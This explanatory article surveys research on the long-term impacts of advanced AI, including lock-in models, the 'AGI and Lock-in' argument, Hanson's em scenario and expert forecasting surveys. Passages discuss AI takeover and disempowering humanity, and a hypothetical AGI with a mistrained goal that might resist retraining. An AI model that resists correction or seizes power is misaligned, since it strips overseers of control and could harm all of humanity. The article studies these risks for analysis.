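# The long-term impacts of advanced AI: proposed pathways, and the arguments for and against the long-run view

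## What counts as a long-term impact of AI

A long-term impact of artificial intelligence (AI) is an effect that many future generations would feel, not only the present one or the next. Hospitals, banks and police forces already use AI, and much of the discussion of its effects concerns people alive now. Researchers who study long-term impacts ask how AI might alter science, war, political power, public knowledge or moral values for a century or more, and whether the result would be good or bad. They come from philosophy, computer science, economics, law and political science, and they disagree about a great deal, including how much of this anyone can usefully study in advance.

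### Four types of impact, five areas

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, by the Cambridge researchers Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), defines long-term impacts as those that matter in the "far future". Following the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, they define the far future as everything from some time *t* onwards, where *t* is a surprisingly long time after the decision to develop or deploy an AI technology. They suggest 100 years, so for a system that a company decides to release in 2026, the far future begins around 2126. The definition doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is or how soon its effects begin, so an effect that starts immediately counts if it still matters in 2126.

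Clarke and Whittlestone look for four types of impact:

- **A changed chance of global catastrophe**, meaning serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. AI might, for example, help someone discover a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people.
- **A changed chance of premature human extinction.**
- **Lock-in**, a state in which an important aspect of the world stays fixed for an extremely long time. Their example is a totalitarian regime that AI makes robust enough to persist.
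- **Other trajectory change**, meaning any other persistent change in how good the world is at every point in the far future, such as the end of all disease.

The first three types concern probabilities, which AI can raise or lower. An AI early-warning system that halves the chance of a catastrophic pandemic has an impact of the first type, even if no pandemic would have happened without it.

Global catastrophe is the hardest case to fit under the definition. The world could recover within a few generations from a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people, and the disaster would then have little effect on the far future. Here Clarke and Whittlestone rely on separate arguments by the researcher Nick Beckstead that catastrophes can affect the far future. Extinction needs no such argument. Many writers use "existential risk" to mean extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's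 prospects, though some restrict it to extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) uses the broader meaning and includes any risk at least comparable to extinction in moral significance.

Clarke and Whittlestone also leave out a fifth type of impact that some authors include, the mere speeding-up of economic, scientific or moral development. They find the arguments for including it less certain. The omission matters because many people hope AI will speed up progress. A cure that arrives ten years early greatly benefits patients in that decade, but it counts as a long-term impact only if its early arrival has lasting effects.

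Clarke and Whittlestone surveyed papers on the societal impacts of AI, picked out potential impacts of the four types, grouped these into five areas and then researched each area further. The areas are scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, epistemic processes (how a society produces information and decides what to believe), and the values that steer humanity's future. Clarke and Whittlestone give no search terms and no rule for including a paper, so the five areas are best read as a convenient grouping, and other researchers might have ended up with four or seven.

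Each area is a way AI could bring about long-term impacts, and one area can lead to several types of impact. Faster science, for example, could produce the pathogen or end disease. The area of values includes the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it acts on somebody's values, whether those belong to one person, an organisation or all of humanity. By that definition, a system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned, so solving the alignment problem would not by itself rule out a bad kind of lock-in.

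The pair drew three takeaways from the survey and did not claim any of them as original. One is that advanced AI could be very good or very bad for humanity, and that which it will be is not yet settled. Another is that long-term impacts do not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Many of the impacts could come from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of separate programs that together cover the tasks a general intelligence could do. Some, such as accidental military escalation or a collapse of trust in information, could plausibly come from a collection with many more gaps.

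There are several proposed pathways, and each could be sufficient by itself for AI to have a long-term impact. The case therefore doesn't depend on AI systems escaping human control, since a small group of people might use perfectly obedient systems to hold on to power. This leaves open how likely each pathway is.

### General-purpose technology, transformative AI and AGI

Clarke and Whittlestone argue that AI could have lasting effects because it could be a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use unusually widely, that prompts complementary inventions and that has a lot of room to improve. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, adds that such a technology often brings a new "method of invention", and he thinks AI likely qualifies.

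Earlier technologies also took time to have large effects. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the sectors that first used it made up a small part of the British economy. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, similarly argues that general-purpose technologies typically transform economies, armies and politics, but in a gradual and staggered way. He allows that AI could go further, and that if it eventually replaced human labour in most domains, the closest parallels would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions.

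That larger possibility is called transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The philanthropic researcher Holden Karnofsky proposed this definition in 2016. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared it with three rival definitions and found all four somewhat ambiguous. They think every transformative change is *practically irreversible*, meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. These changes fall into three levels, depending on how broad and how extreme they are.

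A *narrowly transformative* technology irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. A *transformative* one changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. A *radically transformative* one shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for the third level, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative" alone for the second, so the same phrase can mean two quite different sizes of change. "Lock-in" also covers very different cases. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and is now very hard to replace, but the term can also mean a regime that nobody can ever remove.

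Both terms describe AI's effects on society, whereas AGI describes what a system can do, and its definitions vary more. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this definition partly for leaving out physical tasks such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, with a score from 0% to 100% based on the test batteries that psychologists use on people.

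The AI systems that researchers scored in 2025 fell short of that standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls their profile "jagged" because they were strong on tasks that needed knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. Those systems are now old, but their jaggedness illustrates why AGI is a poor test for long-term impact. A system with almost no long-term memory could still design a pathogen or help run a police state.

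### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People who work on AI and society often sort their concerns into "near-term" and "long-term" issues, but not all long-term impacts fall into the second group. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed published uses of the two terms and found that they mix several criteria, sometimes within one author's pair of definitions. For instance, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. Under these definitions, a problem that today's software will cause for the first time in 2080 is neither near-term nor long-term.

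Prunkl and Whittlestone replace "near-term" and "long-term" with four dimensions, each a spectrum: how advanced the AI is (*capabilities*), how far into the future its effects reach (*impacts*), how well anyone understands those effects (*certainty*), and how large they are (*extremity*).

Two cases, one real and one hypothetical, show how the dimensions are useful. The first is the Chinese authorities' use of facial recognition to surveil Uighurs and other minorities, which Clarke and Whittlestone cite among AI's existing harms. In the second, a system far more capable than any that exists today runs the logistics of a single Olympic Games better than any human team could, then is retired after the closing ceremony, and nothing else changes.

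| Dimension | Facial recognition for state surveillance | Advanced system for one Olympic Games |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Far beyond current |
| Impacts | Immediate, and possibly felt for generations | A few weeks |
| Certainty | Present use is known; persistence is speculative | Speculative, since no such system exists |
| Extremity | Severe for those under surveillance, and potentially society-wide | Small |

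Anyone who sorts by capabilities will call the cameras near-term and the Olympic system long-term. Under Clarke and Whittlestone's definition, however, the cameras may well have a long-term impact and the Olympic system has none. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that widespread surveillance, already feasible for a government with enough money, could irreversibly change how well authoritarian states can suppress dissent. They add that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. The "possibly" in the table is therefore a significant qualification, and the conditions under which an effect persists need a separate argument.

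The Olympic case is artificial in that whoever could build such a system could presumably build others, and those might change a great deal. "Long-term" properly describes an effect rather than a system, since a single system can have both brief and lasting effects.

Placing a case on these dimensions takes judgement. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude racial and gender bias in image and language software from their framework because they infer from humanity's progress against such bias over the past century that it is reversible to a significant degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone, by contrast, ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. Past progress is some evidence for reversibility, but it is weaker evidence if the new systems also affect who can demand the reversal.

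Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity, unlike the other two dimensions, mainly as reasons why a researcher picks one problem over another. These reasons often conflict, because the most extreme impacts tend to be the most speculative. People who argue about "near" and "long" instead can miss what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume superhuman AI was imminent. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk in advance.

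The 2022 survey is also most dated on capabilities. Clarke and Whittlestone took several of their examples from the period of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Their example of an automated research assistant was Elicit, which helped with literature reviews and brainstorming, and they could still write that AI failures looked like amusing anecdotes. By late 2026 AI systems carry out long programming and research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a "time horizon", which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explains as the time people need for software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of solving. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models can finish tasks of about one working week. Other evidence gives reason to discount such figures. METR also asked models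 to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. But Naam too calls the real-world capabilities impressive, and they are well beyond anything Elicit could do in 2022, so "advanced AI" no longer refers only to systems in the distant future.

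## What makes an effect of AI last

An effect can be large without lasting. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that if Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else probably would have soon afterwards. Edison gave people electric light earlier, but it's unclear whether he changed anything about the world a century later. His contribution plausibly "washed out". An effect can also wash out because someone later undoes it, as when a new government repeals a law.

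In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider a general version of this worry, which they call the washing-out hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the expected difference in value between two actions shrinks over time, so fast that near-term effects matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions. It is probably true of a company's choice to release a slightly better translation program this year instead of next year.

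### Persistent states

The exceptions they have in mind involve *persistent states*. A persistent state is a set of conditions the world could be in, each specifying the world at a single moment down to the finest detail. Once the world enters the set, it stays there for an extremely long time on average, though plenty can change within it. An action has lasting effects if the world could soon settle into one of several persistent states, some much better than others, and the action changes how likely each one is.

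Human extinction is their clearest example, since the chance that humans would evolve again is tiny. MacAskill has since qualified this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. Extinction might therefore have more effect on who lives here than on whether anyone does.

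An AI takeover is similar, because an AI that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be bad for the far future must think the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to compare, say, a future under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance. This is a problem for people who think the effects of everything short of extinction fade over time but also want to prevent AI takeover for the sake of the far future.

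### Significance, persistence and contingency

In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill asks three questions about any state of affairs that an action brings about: how much value it adds while it lasts (significance), how long it lasts (persistence), and how far it depended on the action (contingency). MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give these a formal version. Suppose some feature of the world lasts for a time *T* if an event happens. Let Δ*T* be the part of that time due to the event, and Δ*V* the value the event adds. Then:

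- significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*
- persistence = *T*
- contingency = Δ*T* / *T*

Significance, persistence and contingency multiply to Δ*V*, the total value the event adds. In their example, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. With the event it exists in all four periods, and without the event it would exist only in the middle two. The event therefore adds 1 + 8 = 9 over two extra periods. Significance is the average value of those extra periods, 4.5. Persistence is 4 because the feature lasts four periods, and contingency is 1/2 because two of the four depend on the event. The product is 4.5 × 4 × 1/2 = 9.

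The formula can also be used to measure Edison's contribution. Suppose people use electric light for 1,000 years, and that it would have arrived two years later without Edison. Persistence is very high, but contingency is only 2/1,000, so Edison's contribution is two years of electric light. Those two years greatly benefited people at the time but have no obvious value to anyone in 2126.

MacAskill and colleagues say the definitions are most intuitive when an event makes a feature last longer without changing how good or bad it is in the meantime. They offer alternative definitions for other cases and don't claim that either set is definitive.

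### How long a regime survives

AI might change persistence more than any other factor. Suppose a regime has a constant yearly chance *p* of ending. Its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and its expected duration is 1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … = 1/*p* years.

| Yearly chance of ending | Expected duration | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
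| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting *p* from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the chance of lasting 1,000 years by more than 8,000. The table also shows that an effect can be long-term without being locked in. If the far future begins after 100 years, a regime with a 1% yearly risk of ending has a better than one-in-three chance of reaching it, even though the regime isn't permanent.

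A constant *p* fits some historical cases surprisingly well. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, or a yearly risk of about 6.7%. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the rate at which empires collapsed didn't depend on their age either. But Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk rose over the first 200 years before levelling off.

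An article on the website Resilience mentions another study of historical crises, in which the average polity lasted 201 years. On the constant-risk model, that gives a *p* of about 0.5% and a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. These figures are a reasonable baseline for regimes whose rulers die and whose soldiers can change sides. The case for AI-enabled lock-in is that a regime with advanced AI would not need to depend on mortal rulers or on soldiers who can change sides.

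### Which causes of collapse AI could remove

When each cause of collapse is fairly unlikely in any one year, *p* is roughly the sum of the separate risks. AI might reduce at least four of them:

- Succession. Rulers die, and they can't fix the values of their heirs, whereas a digital mind doesn't age. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI that closely imitated him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.
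- Rebellion. Greaves and MacAskill describe an AI police force that prevents revolts and an AI army that would never stage a coup. MacAskill adds that rulers may be able to choose the preferences of most new minds, and a population built to endorse its ruler would need no surveillance.
- Drift of goals. Officials reinterpret a founder's aims and people change their minds. A stored AI system could keep the original goals. People who learned to edit their own minds might also fix their beliefs, like a zealot who makes his faith immune to evidence.
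- Outside rivals. A regime that dominated the world would have none, and one that could always defend itself cheaply would have little to fear from them.

How long a regime lasts depends more on the risks that remain than on how many it has removed. Suppose succession, rebellion, drift and rivals each contribute 0.25 percentage points to a 1% yearly risk that the regime ends. If it used AI to eliminate the first three, it would still face a 0.25% yearly risk from rivals. Its expected duration would rise from 100 to 400 years, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 8%. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to cut the total yearly risk to about 1 in 1.4 million, so it could not neglect any cause.

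Contingency works differently here than in Edison's case. Suppose an AI system cuts a regime's yearly risk of falling from 1% to 0.1%, and a competitor would sell the system five years later if the first company refused. The first company's sale then adds about 44 expected years to the regime's life, rather than just five, because without the system the regime has a roughly 5% chance of falling before the competitor can sell to it. So a short delay can have a lasting effect if something might be decided in the meantime. Clarke and Whittlestone similarly argue that the gain from AI tools that speed up moral progress might disappear over time, but could last if it came before an irreversible decision, for instance about global institutions.

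### The argument of "AGI and Lock-in"

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could preserve and enforce goals for very long periods. They define lock-in as happening when the long-run outcome for some feature of the world is notably uncertain before a certain moment, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability after it.

MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, though he finds the term "lock-in" awkward and prefers "persistent path-dependence". A definition that required escape to be impossible would leave out rulers who could change course but never will, and one that required society to stop changing would leave out a society stuck forever in a cycle of boom and bust.

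As Forethought's essay retells the argument, it begins by assuming that, after the arrival of AGI, a single power dominates the world and wants to preserve some constitution indefinitely. The constitution can be very complex. The dominant power then does the following:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives this AGI the means of enforcement. Either the AGI runs the country, or all military and police AIs obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal systems and refer disputes to the AGI.
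3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. It periodically reloads the original AGI, which checks whether the enforcing systems still hold to their original goals after years of learning.

Human institutions have no equivalent to reloading a stored AI system. A church or a state can keep its founding text for centuries, but it must rely on new people to interpret it. MacAskill compares reloading to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

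The argument shows how goals could persist if the dominant power can build such an AGI and nobody stops it, but it doesn't by itself establish how likely either condition is. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he described lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case. He called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report backed it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* is a more careful version of the idea, but several of its assumptions remain open to question.

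### Where the argument could fail

The original goals might contain errors. Clarke and Whittlestone write that developers can program AI systems, unlike humans, to pursue the same goals reliably over a long period, but also that nobody has yet solved the alignment problem. Both claims can be true, because a system can reliably pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the founders want an AGI to protect free speech, but training instead gives it the goal of minimising complaints about censorship. Reloading the original version would reveal no drift, because it has the same fault. The founders might notice the problem and try to retrain the system, but a system built to resist tampering might also resist retraining.

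Errors therefore don't necessarily prevent lock-in, and might lock in something that nobody chose. So the argument gives more support to the claim that *some* goals could persist than to the claim that the founders' goals could.

Durable software doesn't settle whether an AI's effects will last. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes MacAskill's reasoning that an AGI can outlive its hardware because software can be copied with high fidelity. Perfect copies preserve the weights, but they still have to apply old goals to situations that didn't exist when the goals were written. Even the original AGI might respond to those situations differently than its designers would have.

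Competition is a more direct threat if no single power dominates. A state whose AI systems enforce a fixed constitution can't adopt new practices that the constitution forbids, even if they make its neighbours richer or stronger. Tokugawa Japan largely gave up firearms and kept its samurai-dominated order for over 200 years, then had to readopt them to repel the threat of Western colonisation. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a blog post critical of MacAskill's book, points out that China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of great intellectual diversity, coincided with the Warring States period. The post treats the absence of empire as good for value pluralism, but doesn't claim that having many powers guarantees it. If that's right, rivalry tends to prevent values from being locked in, so lock-in depends largely on whether the rivalry ends.

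MacAskill describes how a world of rival powers could still become fixed. Countries might sign a treaty that AGIs enforce, and build all their military and police AIs to obey it. Each country would need to verify the others' systems, which would take major advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. MacAskill claims only that this is possible in principle.

Alternatively, defence might become permanently easier than attack. The precedents count against this, since castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way past them. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be different, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. This is speculative, and it would mainly fix who holds which resources, while each owner's values could still change.

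Unexpected events could also upset a lasting order. MacAskill argues that advanced AI would forecast much better than people do, that a technologically advanced society could manage floods and epidemics, and that inventions would stop upsetting the order once a society had discovered nearly everything. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly before settling in one slot, to show that a turbulent past doesn't imply a turbulent future. But friction makes the ball settle, and it's much less clear what would make a society settle. MacAskill's answer is that inventions run out. But he also expects AGI to bring explosive technological progress before that happens, so a regime would face new technologies at the fastest rate in history just when its methods of control were newest.

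Even a very small leftover risk adds up over time. If an effect has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of being ended by a surprise, its expected duration is 10,000 years. That is easily long-term, but far short of the millions of years that some advocates of the argument discuss. Recorded history covers only about 5,000 years, which is too short to tell from past cases whether the true figure would be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

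This uncertainty gives the sceptic only limited support. Suppose someone is 90% confident that an AI-backed regime would have an ordinary 1% yearly risk of collapse, and assigns the remaining 10% to a yearly risk of 0.01%. The regime then has about a 9% chance of lasting 1,000 years and an expected duration of 1,090 years. Nearly all of both numbers comes from the scenario this person considers unlikely. Dismissing lock-in on grounds of persistence alone therefore requires being very confident that the argument fails.

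### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill argues in a 2025 essay for Forethought that rulers could start with much less than this whole apparatus. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. If they use those years to secure another 20, those 20 to secure another 40, and so on, their short hold on power becomes indefinite. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

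The constant-*p* model can't represent this, because the yearly risk keeps falling. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders have a 5% chance of losing power in each stage, however long the stage is. They would then have about a 70% chance of lasting seven stages, or 1,270 years. If they instead faced the 5% risk every 10 years, the chance would be about 0.15%. MacAskill doesn't give failure rates, and the leaders' chance of lasting depends on whether the risk per stage stays that low as the stages get longer.

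The historical evidence gives little support for that. Arbesman found that the risk of collapse stayed the same as empires aged, and Scheffer and colleagues found that it rose before levelling off. Many rulers must have tried to use one decade in power to secure the next, yet states did not become steadily safer with age in either data set. MacAskill would presumably reply that those rulers lacked the relevant technology. That is true, but it means the case for escape velocity depends on the mechanisms rather than on any track record.

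There is better evidence that people would try to lock in their values. MacAskill cites the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, in which Pope Innocent III set out to eradicate the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. He also notes that people with decent values might want lock-in, if only to prevent a later fascist takeover.

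MacAskill counts an effect as persistent path-dependence only if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. He thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to meet this standard. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He doesn't derive the figure, so it's best read as a considered guess. About two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100, which makes the estimate more moderate than talk of lock-in might suggest.

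## How long-term impacts are surveyed and forecast

MacAskill's figure for how much of the future this century will determine is one person's guess. Other researchers have tried to be more systematic by reviewing the literature, working out one scenario in detail, extrapolating from past progress, or surveying large numbers of experts. Researchers use these methods to answer different questions, and nobody can yet check the results against the world in 2126.

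### Reviewing the literature

Clarke and Whittlestone's survey is a literature review, useful for finding out which mechanisms people have proposed and where they disagree. But it gives no probabilities, so readers can't use it to tell whether an AI-backed totalitarian regime is more likely than an engineered pandemic. Counting the papers on each wouldn't help much, since researchers write about what interests them and twenty papers can all rest on one original argument.

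Reviewers also can't find effects that nobody has written about, and these gaps can carry over into other methods. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The list came from an earlier review, which had sorted most of the 1,725 risks in 74 existing frameworks into 24 groups. One was risk to the welfare of AI systems, but the scale for rating harm had no category for harm to an AI. The experts had to adapt the category for human and civil rights, and several noted that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a judgement about how much the risk matters.

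### Working out one scenario: "The Age of Em"

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", become cheap, and asks what would follow. An em is a computer model built from a detailed scan of a particular person's brain, and it thinks and acts as that person would. Hanson also assumes that ems arrive before any other human-level AI, and that engineers can copy minds but can't redesign them much. Ems would therefore have human psychology, which lets him apply standard economics and social science to them.

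His argument about wages shows how the method works:

1. Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years, so high wages attract new workers slowly. Copying a trained em takes about as long as copying any other large piece of software.
2. If an em can earn more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another copy.
3. Each new copy competes for the same work, which pushes wages down.
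4. Copying stops being profitable when wages have fallen to roughly the cost of an em's hardware, energy, cooling and space.

If an em costs $1 an hour to run and employers initially pay $50, people will keep making copies until pay is close to $1, and a human who does the same job can't charge much more. Hanson concludes that most ems would work long hours for near-subsistence wages, while humans with investments would live off them.

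He reasons about social life and cities in a similar way. Employers would copy the most productive minds, so most ems would descend from a few hundred people, and copies of the same person would form clans whose members trust each other. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. A signal takes about a millisecond to travel 100 km and back through optical fibre, which would feel like about a second to such an em. Ems who work together would therefore want to be near each other, and Hanson expects them to crowd into a few extremely dense cities that need enormous amounts of cooling.

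Hanson's wage argument assumes unrestricted copying. A government that capped the number of copies could keep wages high, though it would need other governments to do the same. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that owners would select ems for extreme docility, so em society would look more like slavery than a labour market. If engineers did learn to edit minds, they might remove boredom or family feeling, and then much of what Hanson derives from human psychology would no longer apply.

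A chain of inference also becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If a scenario rests on ten independent inferences and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. The detail in Hanson's scenario makes it easy to criticise, which is useful, but detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is.

The assumption about which technology comes first now looks doubtful. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. Meanwhile, AI systems that learn mostly from text have advanced much further. This weakens the scenario as a forecast, but some of the reasoning still holds. The wage argument only requires workers that are cheap to copy and can do whatever people do, and AI systems that don't resemble a brain could meet that condition. Hanson's method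 can show what would follow from cheap ems, but not how likely they are.

### Extrapolating from past progress

Hanson used a much simpler method to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Starting in 2012, he asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the previous twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. This seems sensible, since researchers know their own subfield's past better than the whole field's future.

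*Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), published and updated by the research group AI Impacts, lists 16 entries up to 2017. Nine of them fall between 5% and 10%. Others range from less than 0.5% for explanations that humans can understand to 20% for natural language, with less than 1% for robotic grasping and 1% for computer-assisted training. According to two entries, constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of conditions) had already passed human level. One answer didn't fit the format.

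If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. At 5% that is 400 years, with about 380 remaining after the first 20, and at 10% it is 200 years, with about 180 remaining. AI Impacts drew the weaker conclusion that human-level ability across subfields would take over a century.

The 400-year estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. If each twenty-year period instead brought twice as much progress as the one before, a subfield that covered 5% in the first period would cover 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three, and would finish in about 88 years. AI Impacts' summary mentions only one researcher who observed acceleration, but the full table, which includes later entries, lists four of the nine who answered. Three reported roughly no change and two reported a slowdown.

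Progress since then has been hard to reconcile with the extrapolation. The entries for language imply that reaching human level would take at least a century from the early 1990s, yet language was the basis for the AI systems that now carry out long programming and research tasks. Development may also be speeding up. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check this. Even if it is right, doubling a constant pace would only halve the time remaining, cutting a 400-year estimate to around 200 years. The bigger problem with the extrapolation is that "5% of the way to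 human level" has no unit, so the researchers may have misjudged the distance.

Hanson's figure could still be right for the slowest subfields. Someone could believe that robots will need another century to match human dexterity while expecting AI to affect science, war or politics sooner.

### Asking thousands of researchers

AI Impacts has run a much larger survey four times, with mostly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues answered. Each person who answered the questions about dates gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves.

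Respondents were asked about human-level performance in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

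The successor, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

| Survey round | Respondents | Every task, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap | Median chance of extinction or similar |
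|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 10% |

The last column gives the median estimate of the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its jump to 10% overstates the change in opinion, as the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

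Many researchers see a chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI. In 2023, 68.3% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones in the long run, but 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Portfolio reports that when researchers were asked in 2024 which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

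Individual estimates also vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that in the 2024 round the 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1%, 10% and 25%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, namely efforts to make the chance far smaller. That's plausible for these two numbers, but less so for someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million, and the survey results can't rule that figure out.

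Most of the questions aren't specifically about long-term impacts. In 2023, 73% of respondents thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, but the question covered only the next thirty years. A respondent could be extremely concerned about such a regime and still expect it to fall by 2080. The questions about permanent disempowerment are more relevant, but they leave out lock-in where some humans remain in charge.

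### How much the wording matters

The gap between tasks and occupations is strange because occupations seem to consist of tasks. If machines could do every task by 2047, they should be able to do every occupation by then too. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they offer some possibilities. Respondents to the occupations question had first considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had tried to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over. They may have thought more about physical work, or about adoption, although they were told to consider only feasibility. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the blog post *AI Impacts Survey*, TheZvi suggests that respondents might expect humans to bar AI from at least one job, but this too would mean they had ignored the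 instruction about feasibility.

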